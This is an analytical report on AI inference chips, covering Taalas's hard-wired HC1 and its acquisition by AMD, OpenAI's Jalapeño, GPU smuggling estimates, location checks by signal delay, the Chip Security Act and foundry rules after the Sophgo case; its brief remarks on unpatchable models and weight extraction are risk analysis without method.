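The owner can adjust two things, the context window (the amount of text the model takes into account at once) and a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a set of small add-on weights that the chip holds in SRAM. If one layer of a model multiplies its input by a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, 16.8 million in all, a rank-16 adapter adds two grids of 4,096 by 16, which together hold about 131,000 numbers. The chip multiplies the input by the fixed grid, multiplies it separately by the two smaller grids in turn, and adds the results. With less than 1% more parameters, the owner can teach the model a house style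 or the vocabulary of a trade, but an adapter can't turn an 8-billion-parameter model into a much more capable one.

Making the first chip compact also reduced the model's quality. Taalas stored the parameters as a mixture of three-bit and six-bit numbers, and Bajic concedes in the company's launch post, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, that the model does somewhat worse than the same model on a GPU. A Taalas contractor who worked on evaluation writes more bluntly in *Taalas HC1* that the compression "clearly impacts model quality". Taalas plans to use a standard four-bit format in the second generation, HC2.

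### What a new model costs

To build a chip for a new model, Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, so the factory can reuse nearly all its masks, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen into working cards in two months.

The company's cost estimate is harder to interpret. Paresh Kharya, its head of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it "in reasonable volumes". By that ratio, a developer who spent $1 billion on training would pay about $10 million for chips. The article describes hypothetical orders of a few hundred thousand chips or more, but $10 million for 300,000 chips is about $33 each, far less than a die of that size costs to make. Kharya's ratio probably covers the new masks and a modest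 first batch.

Taalas has not publicly shown the two-month turnaround either. The HC1 appeared in February 2026, 19 months after the model it runs. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, took this as a sign of a long lead time. That is a little unfair, because Taalas spent much of that period designing the chip itself. A second model on the same chip would be a better test. In February Bajic expected a mid-sized reasoning model in the company's labs by spring and a frontier model on HC2 in the winter. AMD's purchase announcement in August mentioned neither, and in October HC2 was still due around the turn of the year, according to Nexithon Technologies' investment commentary *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026).

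The method costs more for large models. HC2 should hold about 20 billion parameters per chip, so a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2.6 would need 50 chips, far fewer than the thousand LPUs needed just to store it. But each chip would hold a different slice of the model, so Taalas would have to prepare 50 different pairs of masks and repeat the work for the next model.

Taalas has published a comparison between its hardware and Nvidia's B200 GPU on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The Next Platform guessed that the Taalas system used about 35 cards. The model would need 84 chips at the HC1's density and 34 at the HC2's. If the guess is right, the comparison was a projection for the HC2, which Taalas had not yet made.

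### Speed for one user and total output

The headline speed is real. When heise's *AI inference cast in silicon* tried the public chatbot, it measured almost 16,000 tokens per second. The article also collects speeds for other hardware running the same model:

| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
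| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | Nvidia |

The HC1 is about 74 times as fast as the H200 here, but one HC1 can't necessarily replace 74 GPUs, because a GPU's operator can batch many users together. If an H200 could sustain 230 tokens per second for each of 74 users, it would produce as much text as an HC1 serving one user.

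A rough calculation suggests that an H200 serving many users at once might match the HC1's 17,000 tokens per second in total, though each user's speed drops as more join. The H200's TPP of about 15,800 corresponds to 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion operations per token, so the GPU's arithmetic would support up to 123,000 tokens per second. Real servers fall well short of such ceilings.

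Whether it could do so depends on the HC1's total output when many people use it at once, which Taalas has not published. If the chip gives all its circuits to one user at a time, its total is 17,000 tokens per second. But a model processes each token in a series of layers, and if the chip has separate circuits for each layer, it could work on one user's token in the first layer while working on another user's in the twentieth. Its total output would then be several times higher. Bajic says that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the competition and uses a tenth of the power, but Taalas ran the tests itself and had announced no price at launch.

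Speed per user matters most when a program, such as an AI agent, reads the output. At 17,000 tokens per second, a 1,000-token reply takes 0.06 seconds, but a person does not benefit from that speed because they need several minutes to read the reply.

### AMD's purchase

AMD (2026) announced on August 6 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and completed the purchase on November 17. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, according to a Korean news report that draws on AMD's quarterly filing (박, 2026). Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions that Taalas has yet to meet. A team of 24 had developed Taalas's first chip for only $30 million.

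AMD plans to build Taalas's technology into its own AI chips and to sell systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs, much as Nvidia pairs the LPU with Vera Rubin. Its announcement describes the technology in general terms, as a way to reduce bottlenecks in computation and memory, and does not specify whether future products will hold a complete model, part of one, or parameters that the owner can change.

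### An estimate of the export score

Taalas publishes the HC1's speed in tokens, not operations, so its export score has to be estimated. Llama 3.1 8B uses each of its 8 billion parameters in about one multiply-and-add step per token. At 17,000 tokens per second that makes

8 billion × 17,000 = 136 trillion steps per second,

which the TPP formula doubles and multiplies by the bit length. The parameters have three or six bits, but Taalas has not said how long the numbers are that the chip multiplies them by, and the longer of the two sets the score.

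| Bit length | Estimated TPP | Estimated performance density | Export category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,088 | 1.3 | outside 3A090 |
| 8 | 2,176 | 2.7 | outside 3A090 |
| 16 | 4,352 | 5.3 | 3A090.b |

All three estimates are below the 4,800 TPP threshold for 3A090.a. At eight bits, a common choice, the HC1 would have about a seventh of the H200's TPP and would need no licence under 3A090.

However, BIS asks for the theoretical peak, and 17,000 tokens per second is the speed the HC1 achieves in use for one person. If its peak were only 11% higher, its 8-bit score would pass 2,400 and the chip would fall under 3A090.b. If it can serve several users at once, as a layer-by-layer design might, its peak could also exceed 4,800. The HC2 may exceed 4,800 even if the HC1 does not, since a chip that used 20 billion parameters per token at the HC1's speed would score 5,440 in 8-bit numbers.

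It is also unclear whether BIS would count all of this arithmetic. The formula assumes a circuit that can multiply any two numbers, whereas the HC1 multiplies by constants fixed at the factory. An exporter could argue that the chip has almost no ordinary multiplying capacity, because nobody can use its fixed circuits for another calculation. On that reading, only the circuits for the cache and the adapters would count, and the score would be tiny. BIS could answer that its definition does not require both numbers to be variable. That reading seems more natural, but the rule's drafters probably never considered the question.

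Neither reading reflects what the buyer gets. A hard-wired chip is only as useful as the model inside it, but its TPP would be about the same whether Taalas built in a small model from 2024 or part of the best model available today. To judge an export sensibly, BIS would have to consider which model the chip contains, which isn't a criterion in 3A090. This gap hardly matters for the HC1, since anyone can download its model, Llama 3.1 8B, and, as heise notes, run a compressed version very slowly on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer.

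The design also avoids US controls on HBM because it contains no HBM. A Chinese company that worked out Taalas's method could try it on the 7-nanometre processes that Chinese factories already have. However, the owner of a hard-wired chip has to order new chips from a factory to change models, whereas a GPU's owner can download a new model in an afternoon. Export controls on chip factories would therefore affect a buyer of hard-wired chips every time a better model came out.

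### Models that nobody can recall or patch

A hard-wired chip cannot change its parameters, so it cannot train a model, and the model in it will never become much more capable. This may reassure a regulator who worries mainly about training, but the chip could still help someone train another model. An HC1 running continuously generates about 1.5 billion tokens a day, and a chip with a strong model built in would be a cheap source of training text for other models.

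The permanence becomes a problem if the model turns out to be unsafe. A company that serves its model over the internet can withdraw it, retrain it to refuse a newly discovered kind of request, or replace it overnight. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't withdraw them, but users who want a corrected version can install it. The owner of a hard-wired chip can't install a corrected version, so any prompt that defeats the model's safeguards will keep working on every copy of the chip.

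The owner has partial remedies. A data centre operator can use a separate filter to check the model's inputs and outputs, or switch the cards off. A developer could also train an adapter for the HC1 that makes the model refuse more, and send it out as a software update, but an owner can also load an adapter that makes the model refuse less. All of these remedies depend on the owner wanting to use them, and someone who bought the chip for its lack of restrictions would not.

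The owner would also hold the parameters in physical form. Enthusiasts have copied old mask ROMs by photographing the chips under a microscope. A 6-nanometre chip would be far harder to read, and Taalas's secret encoding would add to the difficulty, but a well-funded laboratory might still try to extract a closed model sold in this form. If Anthropic and OpenAI ordered such chips, as The Next Platform imagines, this risk would give them a reason to keep the chips in their own data centres.

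Consumer devices are the harder case. *AI baked into silicon*, an essay on hard-wired models, suggests that they could go into wearables such as Meta's smart glasses, where they would save battery power and work without a network. Buyers would be stuck with the original model, and the essay points out that manufacturers might welcome this because it would give people a reason to buy a new device the next year. Taalas itself aims at data centres, according to heise, and a 200-watt chip uses too much power for a pair of glasses.

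A smaller, slower version of the HC1 might work in a phone. The HC1 uses about 0.012 joules per token, so at 50 tokens per second, faster than most people read, it would need about 0.6 watts if its power fell in proportion to its speed. The actual figure would be higher because idle transistors leak current. A model with a billion parameters would take up roughly an eighth of the HC1's silicon, about as much as a phone's main processor. No register of AI chips could keep track of millions of such devices, and a manufacturer that wanted to correct the model would have to send out adapters or recall the devices.

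How much this matters depends on the model. A billion-parameter model that transcribes speech does little harm if it stays in use for ten years. A frontier model that can find security holes in software could do more harm, and it might fit on 50 HC2 cards. If each card drew 200 watts, as the HC1 does, together they would draw ten kilowatts, too little to stand out the way a large training cluster does.

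### Which models would be worth fixing

Leading models are poor candidates for building into silicon because developers replace them every few months. If a model led its field for six months and Taalas needed two months to put it into silicon, the chip would carry a leading model for four months. With a three-month lead, it would do so for one. The next model would then make the chip obsolete, as a change of algorithm did to some cryptocurrency mining machines. The Next Platform argued in February that major releases were slowing down and that users were becoming attached to their models, citing the complaints when OpenAI moved people from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Nexithon Technologies, however, wrote in October that models turn over in weeks.

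A hard-wired chip may be worth buying despite a short life if it is cheap enough. Suppose a data centre keeps a GPU for five years. If a hard-wired chip with the same output cost a twentieth as much, as Taalas claims, it would need to last only three months to match the GPU on cost. But if Taalas's claim reflects speed for one user, and a busy GPU produces about as much text in total as the chip, the advantage shrinks and the chip needs to last much longer.

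Peddie's *Taalas bets on hard‑wired models to beat GPUs at inference* describes the target as "stable, high‑volume models". Models that transcribe speech, translate routine messages or sort customer emails probably qualify, because one that does its job well enough this year will still do so next year. Nexithon Technologies also suggests coding assistants, which seems wrong, since programmers have good reason to switch when a better one appears.

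The best use for these chips may be to run the small draft model in speculative decoding. Because the main model checks the draft model's guesses, an ageing draft model slows the system but does not reduce the quality of its output. An adapter could bring the guesses closer to the output of a new main model. This use would suit AMD's plan to combine Taalas's technology with its GPUs, though AMD has not said it intends to use the chips this way.

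These are mostly small models, which would also do the least harm if nobody could recall them. But some buyers, such as a government that expects to lose access to foreign AI services, might want a strong model because no one could take it away. Such a buyer would accept an outdated model and might pay for 50 sets of masks to get it.

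## OpenAI's Jalapeño and the tracking of chips that are not sold

OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, to run models in its own computing infrastructure, and for now it does not sell the chip. Governments want to track chips to stop diversion and to learn who holds how much compute. A chip with one owner and no resale market should be hard to smuggle. But a company that keeps its chips has no chip sales to report, so outsiders have less information for estimating its computing capacity.

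### The chip

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño on June 24, 2026. OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking, and Celestica handled boards and racks, according to OpenAI (2026). TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

OpenAI gave more detail in August at Hot Chips, an annual chip design conference. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists 216 gigabytes of HBM, up to 15.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth (about three times the H200's), and up to 13.4 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit numbers. Under the export formula, the 4-bit figure gives a TPP of 13,400 × 4 = 53,600, more than three times the H200's. Jalapeño therefore falls well inside category 3A090, and OpenAI would need a licence to send one to China.

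OpenAI says it went from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts it at about 16 months, counting from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Lorica (2026) mentions hearing nine, 16 and 19 months. Even 16 months is short by the standards of export control. BIS took a year to respond to the A800 and H800, which were existing Nvidia chips with slower links.

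*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three open models. OpenAI ran the tests itself on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, and divided the results by each chip's rated power rather than by the power the whole system drew. The GB200 and GB300 are also a generation behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Still, SemiAnalysis reports that on several open models Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that SemiAnalysis could test.

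Jalapeño is a programmable inference chip that runs models from other developers, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. OpenAI got it running three open models at high performance within two months, although it had not originally planned for them. But OpenAI did not design the chip for training and still depends on Nvidia and others for that, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

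Axios also reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems this year and more in 2027. Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of gigawatt-scale data centres with Microsoft and other partners. At 700 watts per chip, a gigawatt could power at most 1.4 million Jalapeños, and fewer because cooling and networking also use power. OpenAI intends the chip for internal use but has not ruled out a broader rollout (Roach, 2026, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*).

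### The other in-house chips

OpenAI came late to designing its own chips. Google has its tensor processing units (TPUs), some for training and some for inference, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips. Anthropic confirmed in August that it was looking into a chip of its own.

It is hard to say how much of the world's AI compute these chips provide. Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't separate in-house chips from bought GPUs, and four of the five (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) both design chips and buy GPUs in huge numbers. Epoch AI's tally includes the chips that Google and Amazon design but leaves out those from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, so any share for in-house chips calculated from it would be too low by an unknown amount.

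Chips that are not sold are harder to count because they bring in no sales revenue. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, so an analyst who knows roughly what a GPU costs can estimate how many Nvidia sold. For a company that makes chips for itself, an analyst has to work from factory orders, power contracts and whatever the company chooses to announce, such as OpenAI's "gigawatt scale".

### How many GPUs reach China

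A GPU usually changes hands several times. Nvidia sells to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell to cloud companies, data centre operators and distributors, and a cloud company may then rent the finished machine to someone else. The record of who has the GPU can be lost at each sale. Nvidia has publicly said it cannot track its products after selling them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

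The largest recent estimate, from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be up to 1.25 million chips at 1,200 watts each, the rated power of a GB200. SemiAnalysis compares GPU exports from the countries that manufacture them with the data centres and installed GPUs it can find outside China, and has found a persistent surplus of shipments. But a data centre missing from the firm's records looks the same as a smuggled shipment. Outsiders can't easily check the total because much of the data is private and SemiAnalysis sells it to subscribers.

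The public evidence is a gap in trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships to. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's figures and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The gap shows that many servers travel through third countries, but it does not by itself prove smuggling, because the customs code also covers ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

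Nanos and colleagues use prices to separate out the AI servers. The Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. They estimate the value of the AI servers at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 each, that is 27,500 servers, or 220,000 GPUs if every server holds the usual eight. Those GPUs would draw roughly 0.3 gigawatts. The trade figures can therefore account for only about a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest must come from earlier years, other routes (SemiAnalysis believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source) or error.

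Part of the $11 billion may also be legal, since Chinese customs could well have recorded servers with Nvidia's licensed Hopper chips ($2.4 billion in one quarter) as Taiwanese. The price evidence makes large-scale diversion likely, but it doesn't give a reliable count.

*The New York Times* investigated one company, the California server maker Aivres, using thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) reports the finding that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia in the nearly two years up to February 2026, including over $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The machines ultimately served Chinese customers, among them ByteDance and Alibaba. Aivres belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington blacklisted in 2023, but the blacklist did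 not name Aivres itself. This is the best documented of the estimates. It should not be added to the $11 billion, because it covers chips that Chinese companies used in Southeast Asia through a loophole, without bringing them into China.

Prosecutions give only a lower bound on chip smuggling, since they cover only the cases that investigators found. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media, and the charges are allegations. Singapore prosecutors had earlier charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. House Democrats are now seeking records on a Singapore investigation involving Nvidia as part of an inquiry into whether US officials mishandled it,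 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Nvidia's position on smuggling has shifted. In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In September 2026 a spokesman told the *Times* that Nvidia doesn't support diversion and sells only to well-known partners. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia has also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

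### What a single owner changes

Jalapeño goes from TSMC through Broadcom and Celestica to OpenAI, where it should stay. No distributor holds stock, and nobody outside OpenAI has a legitimate reason to own one. If a Jalapeño turned up on a second-hand market, investigators would know that something had gone wrong and whom to ask. A second-hand H100 doesn't raise the same suspicion, because thousands of companies own them. Used mining machines also had a busy resale market, and they kept working for whoever bought them.

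A stolen Jalapeño would also be harder to use than a stolen Nvidia chip. Nvidia's programming tools are free and widely known, while OpenAI keeps Jalapeño's software in-house. OpenAI says that each new family of models needs new low-level code for the chip. This protection may not last, because OpenAI designed Jalapeño so that AI could program it. For some parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code from human experts. A thief with a good coding model might manage without OpenAI's software.

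Physical concentration also makes the chips easier to track. OpenAI can connect up to 2,048 Jalapeños in a pod of 16 racks, so an inspector could see thousands of one company's chips in a single building.

But these advantages come from a company keeping its own chips, and many inference ASICs are for sale. Nvidia sells the Groq 3 LPU, AMD plans to sell systems with Taalas technology, and Etched delivered its first rack to a trading firm. Those chips can pass through the same server makers and resellers as GPUs, so a regulator should expect the same problems with them. Google has begun to place its TPUs with outside customers, and OpenAI hasn't ruled out doing the same. A regulator who assumed that in-house chips would stay in-house would have to revise its approach when an owner began supplying them to others.

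The growing number of chip designers also makes tracking harder. When most AI chips came from Nvidia, customs officers had only a few products to recognise, and one company could add a location check to most of the world's supply through a software update. Now Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each have their own designs, and OpenAI is already well into developing its second generation, with a third taking shape. Each company writes its own firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, so each would have to develop and maintain its own check, and an outside auditor would have to understand them all.

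Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish who physically controls it. OpenAI rents most of its hardware, and Broadcom describes Jalapeño data centres run "with Microsoft and other partners". If OpenAI owns the chips and a partner runs the building, a regulator may have to ask both where the chips are.

### Checking location by signal delay

The main technical proposal for tracking chips relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key that identifies it. The server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most

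300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150 × *t* kilometres

from the server. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is less than 750 kilometres away and can't be in China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer in under 17 milliseconds, however good its connection.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may have been busy. Signals in optical fibre also travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight, so a chip often looks farther away than it is. The landmark servers therefore have to be reasonably close to where the chips should be.

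Tim Fist, of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the method would show only which country a chip was in, but that this was far more than BIS knew. The agency could then separate exported chips that were very likely where they should be from those worth investigating.

The chip industry and supporters of tracking disagree about whether the method is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking proposals "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who backs the proposals, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," but concedes that they never put it in writing. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026) includes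 both quotations and adds that Nvidia announced a tool in December 2025, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for tracking, says that working prototypes exist on H100s. The evidence favours Foster, at least for Nvidia's chips. It is weaker for other companies' chips, since a designer who gave a chip no secure place to keep a key may be unable to add one afterwards.

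Location checks may have gone furthest on in-house chips. In 2025, Google tracked the location of its own AI chips and others in its data centres for security reasons, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Google owned the chips, the network and the buildings, so it did not have to persuade a customer to accept the monitoring.

A large part of the case against tracking is that it could drive away customers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the worry that foreign governments would distrust chips that report their location and buy elsewhere, which would undermine the American aim of having the world depend on American hardware. This is a serious objection to tracking the chips Nvidia sells abroad, but it has much less force for a chip that OpenAI installs for itself, because there is no foreign buyer to lose.

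### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). By November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, backed a slate of bills to restrict chip sales to China, which committee members want in the defence package. As of December 5, the Act was not law, and negotiators could still change its text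 or drop it.

The June version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre chips that fall under 3A090 and related categories. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a periodic written assurance from a trustworthy owner, a location check based on signal delay, or something else that Commerce accepts. Foster had originally also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting. The June text moves away from that idea and gives Commerce no mandate to require kill switches or hardware changes.

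For an in-house chip, much depends on where it is:

| Where the chip is | Does the bill apply? | What would probably satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | No | Nothing required |
| Abroad, under a US company's secure control | Yes | The company's own periodic assurance |
| Abroad, with a foreign buyer | Yes | An audit, a location check or similar |

The bill would therefore not cover a Jalapeño in Texas. If OpenAI put Jalapeños in a data centre in Europe, it could probably comply by periodically confirming that it still had them all, provided Commerce agreed that OpenAI kept continuous control of their operation, repair and disposal. This is reasonable for a chip with little risk of diversion, but Commerce would be relying on OpenAI's word.

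The bill takes its scope from 3A090, so it has the same gaps as the export scores. A Taalas HC1 probably scores too low to be covered, as would a cut-down LPU. The June text also extends to "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", which might let Commerce add these chips, but an exporter would have good grounds to dispute what that phrase means.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version the committee passed allows "periodic" audits, which owners could predict, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to issue its first rule. Its first review of possible improvements would be due a year later, and it could then take until the end of 2030 to make them compulsory, by which time OpenAI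 would probably have replaced Jalapeño.

The November 2026 export rule covers some in-house chips sooner than the bill would, because the reporting duty that Morrison Foerster describes also applies when an American company sends its own chips to a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS will therefore have some record of these chips even if Congress never passes the bill. Chips that stay in the United States still create no record, and Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

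### Registers of chips

The June text would also let Commerce keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each. That would be the beginning of a chip register, in which each chip has an entry that its owner must update when the chip moves or changes hands. Malaysia is considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), which cites Reuters. A Malaysian register that recorded tenants as well as owners could cover the Aivres machines that the American blacklist missed.

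A register is only useful if someone checks it, and the checking need not be expensive. Suppose an owner has secretly moved 1% of its chips. An inspector who picks one registered chip at random has a 99% chance of finding it in place. With 300 random picks, the chance of finding every one in place is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

so the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching the owner. The number of picks hardly depends on whether the owner has 20,000 chips or two million. But the cost does depend on how many buildings the chips are in. Checking 300 Jalapeños might mean visits to two or three sites, while 300 GPUs spread among small operators in Southeast Asia could mean visits to 300. The inspector also has to choose the chips and arrive without warning, which is Rehman's point about surprise.

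Random checks can show that registered chips are missing, but they can't show that the register is complete. An owner who never registered a pod of Jalapeños would pass every check, and there would be no customer's purchase record to reveal the omission. A regulator could compare a register of GPUs with Nvidia's sales, but the closest substitute for in-house chips is the factory's own count. Few companies design such chips, and TSMC makes the Jalapeños, so a government could ask each designer how many it had ordered and compare the answers with what the factory shipped.

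## The Sophgo case and checks at the chip factory

A factory's count of the chips it ships helps a regulator only if the factory knows who will end up with them. In October 2024 TSMC found that one of its chips was inside an AI processor from Huawei, which US rules had barred TSMC from supplying since 2020. It matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer with links to the cryptocurrency mining industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with a rule that makes foundries presume an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can trust the designer or the chip is small. In November 2026 BIS removed the size exemption for designers in many countries.

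### How Huawei got TSMC's chips

Sophgo makes AI chips for particular tasks such as video analysis. According to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, Micree Zhan, who heads the mining-machine maker Bitmain, reportedly co-founded Sophgo. This made the affair more puzzling, because Bitmain depends on TSMC's modern processes and heise thought Bitmain was unlikely to risk losing access to them.

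TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, had opened an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's best AI processors, and found a die made by TSMC. Bloomberg Law reported the finding on October 22 in *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), citing people who knew of the unpublished analysis. TechInsights told TSMC, and TSMC told the Commerce Department. After TSMC matched the die to Sophgo's design, it stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered*.

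Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei, as Clarke reported in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. The denial is hard to reconcile with the reported match between its chip and Huawei's. A foundry makes what the customer's design file describes, so if the reports are right, Sophgo sent TSMC a file that produced Huawei's chip. Industry sources quoted in TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) said Huawei had used several proxy firms to place orders in this way.

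Until the teardown, outsiders believed that SMIC, China's leading foundry, made the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* covered published photographs of the die and attributed it to SMIC. It noted that the die had fewer cores than the older Ascend 910, which TSMC made openly. SMIC may well have made some 910Bs, but anyone who counted all of them as Chinese output overestimated what Chinese factories could do.

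Notebookcheck estimates the total at enough dies for nearly three million Ascend chips. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote of "millions of controlled Ascend logic dies" in a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Neither explains the basis for the figure, so only its order of magnitude deserves much trust. Huawei's later 910C combines two logic dies, so three million dies would be enough for 1.5 million of them. SemiAnalysis estimates that up to 1.25 million Nvidia chips were smuggled, which is the same order of magnitude, though an Nvidia chip is usually more powerful.

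It would also have been a large order. If the dies were the size of Taalas's HC1, 815 square millimetres, a standard 300-millimetre wafer would hold about 63 of them, and three million would take nearly 48,000 wafers even with no defects. TSMC knew how many wafers it had made for Sophgo but not what the chips were for.

Huawei had evidently built up a stock of TSMC dies that lasted beyond the ban. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had analysed a 910C, and according to Notebookcheck the teardown again found a TSMC die. TSMC replied that this was the same die as in October 2024, not a newer product.

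In January 2025, the United States added Sophgo to its Entity List, a register of companies that need a licence to receive US technology. Sophgo was one of 16 additions, 14 in China and two in Singapore. Notebookcheck mentions an unconfirmed $1 billion fine for TSMC.

### What the January 2025 rule requires

Before the Sophgo case, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given foundries a list of warning signs. One was an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, which obliged the foundry to make enquiries. In its January 2025 rule, BIS explained why this had failed. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were already fast enough to fall under 3A090, and a customer could also order a die just below the limit and have another company package several together. The foundry could not easily detect either case, because its contract might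 forbid it to analyse the design file, and even with the file it is hard to work out how fast a chip will be.

BIS therefore switched to two criteria that a foundry can check without the customer's help. The foundry knows which process it is using, and it can work with the packaging company to establish how many transistors the finished package contains. The rule covers logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer. The foundry must presume that such a chip falls under 3A090.a, the strictest paragraph, and is meant for data centres. Otherwise a designer could claim the exemption for slower chips not meant for data centres.

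There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised attests that the chip is below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a BIS list does the packaging and confirms the same thing.

The first list of approved designers had 33 names, among them Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It also included Block, the payments company, which designs bitcoin mining chips. Companies with headquarters in China can't join the list. Authorised designers are a separate, provisional group of firms from Taiwan and a set of allied countries, and they can't have a Chinese parent company. They must fill in a vetting form, and the foundry must report to BIS every quarter what it sold them.

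BIS originally planned to limit authorised status from April 2026 to firms that had applied for full approval, and only for 180 days after they applied. In April it moved the date to December 31 and estimated that the delay would lead to 20 more approved designers (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026).

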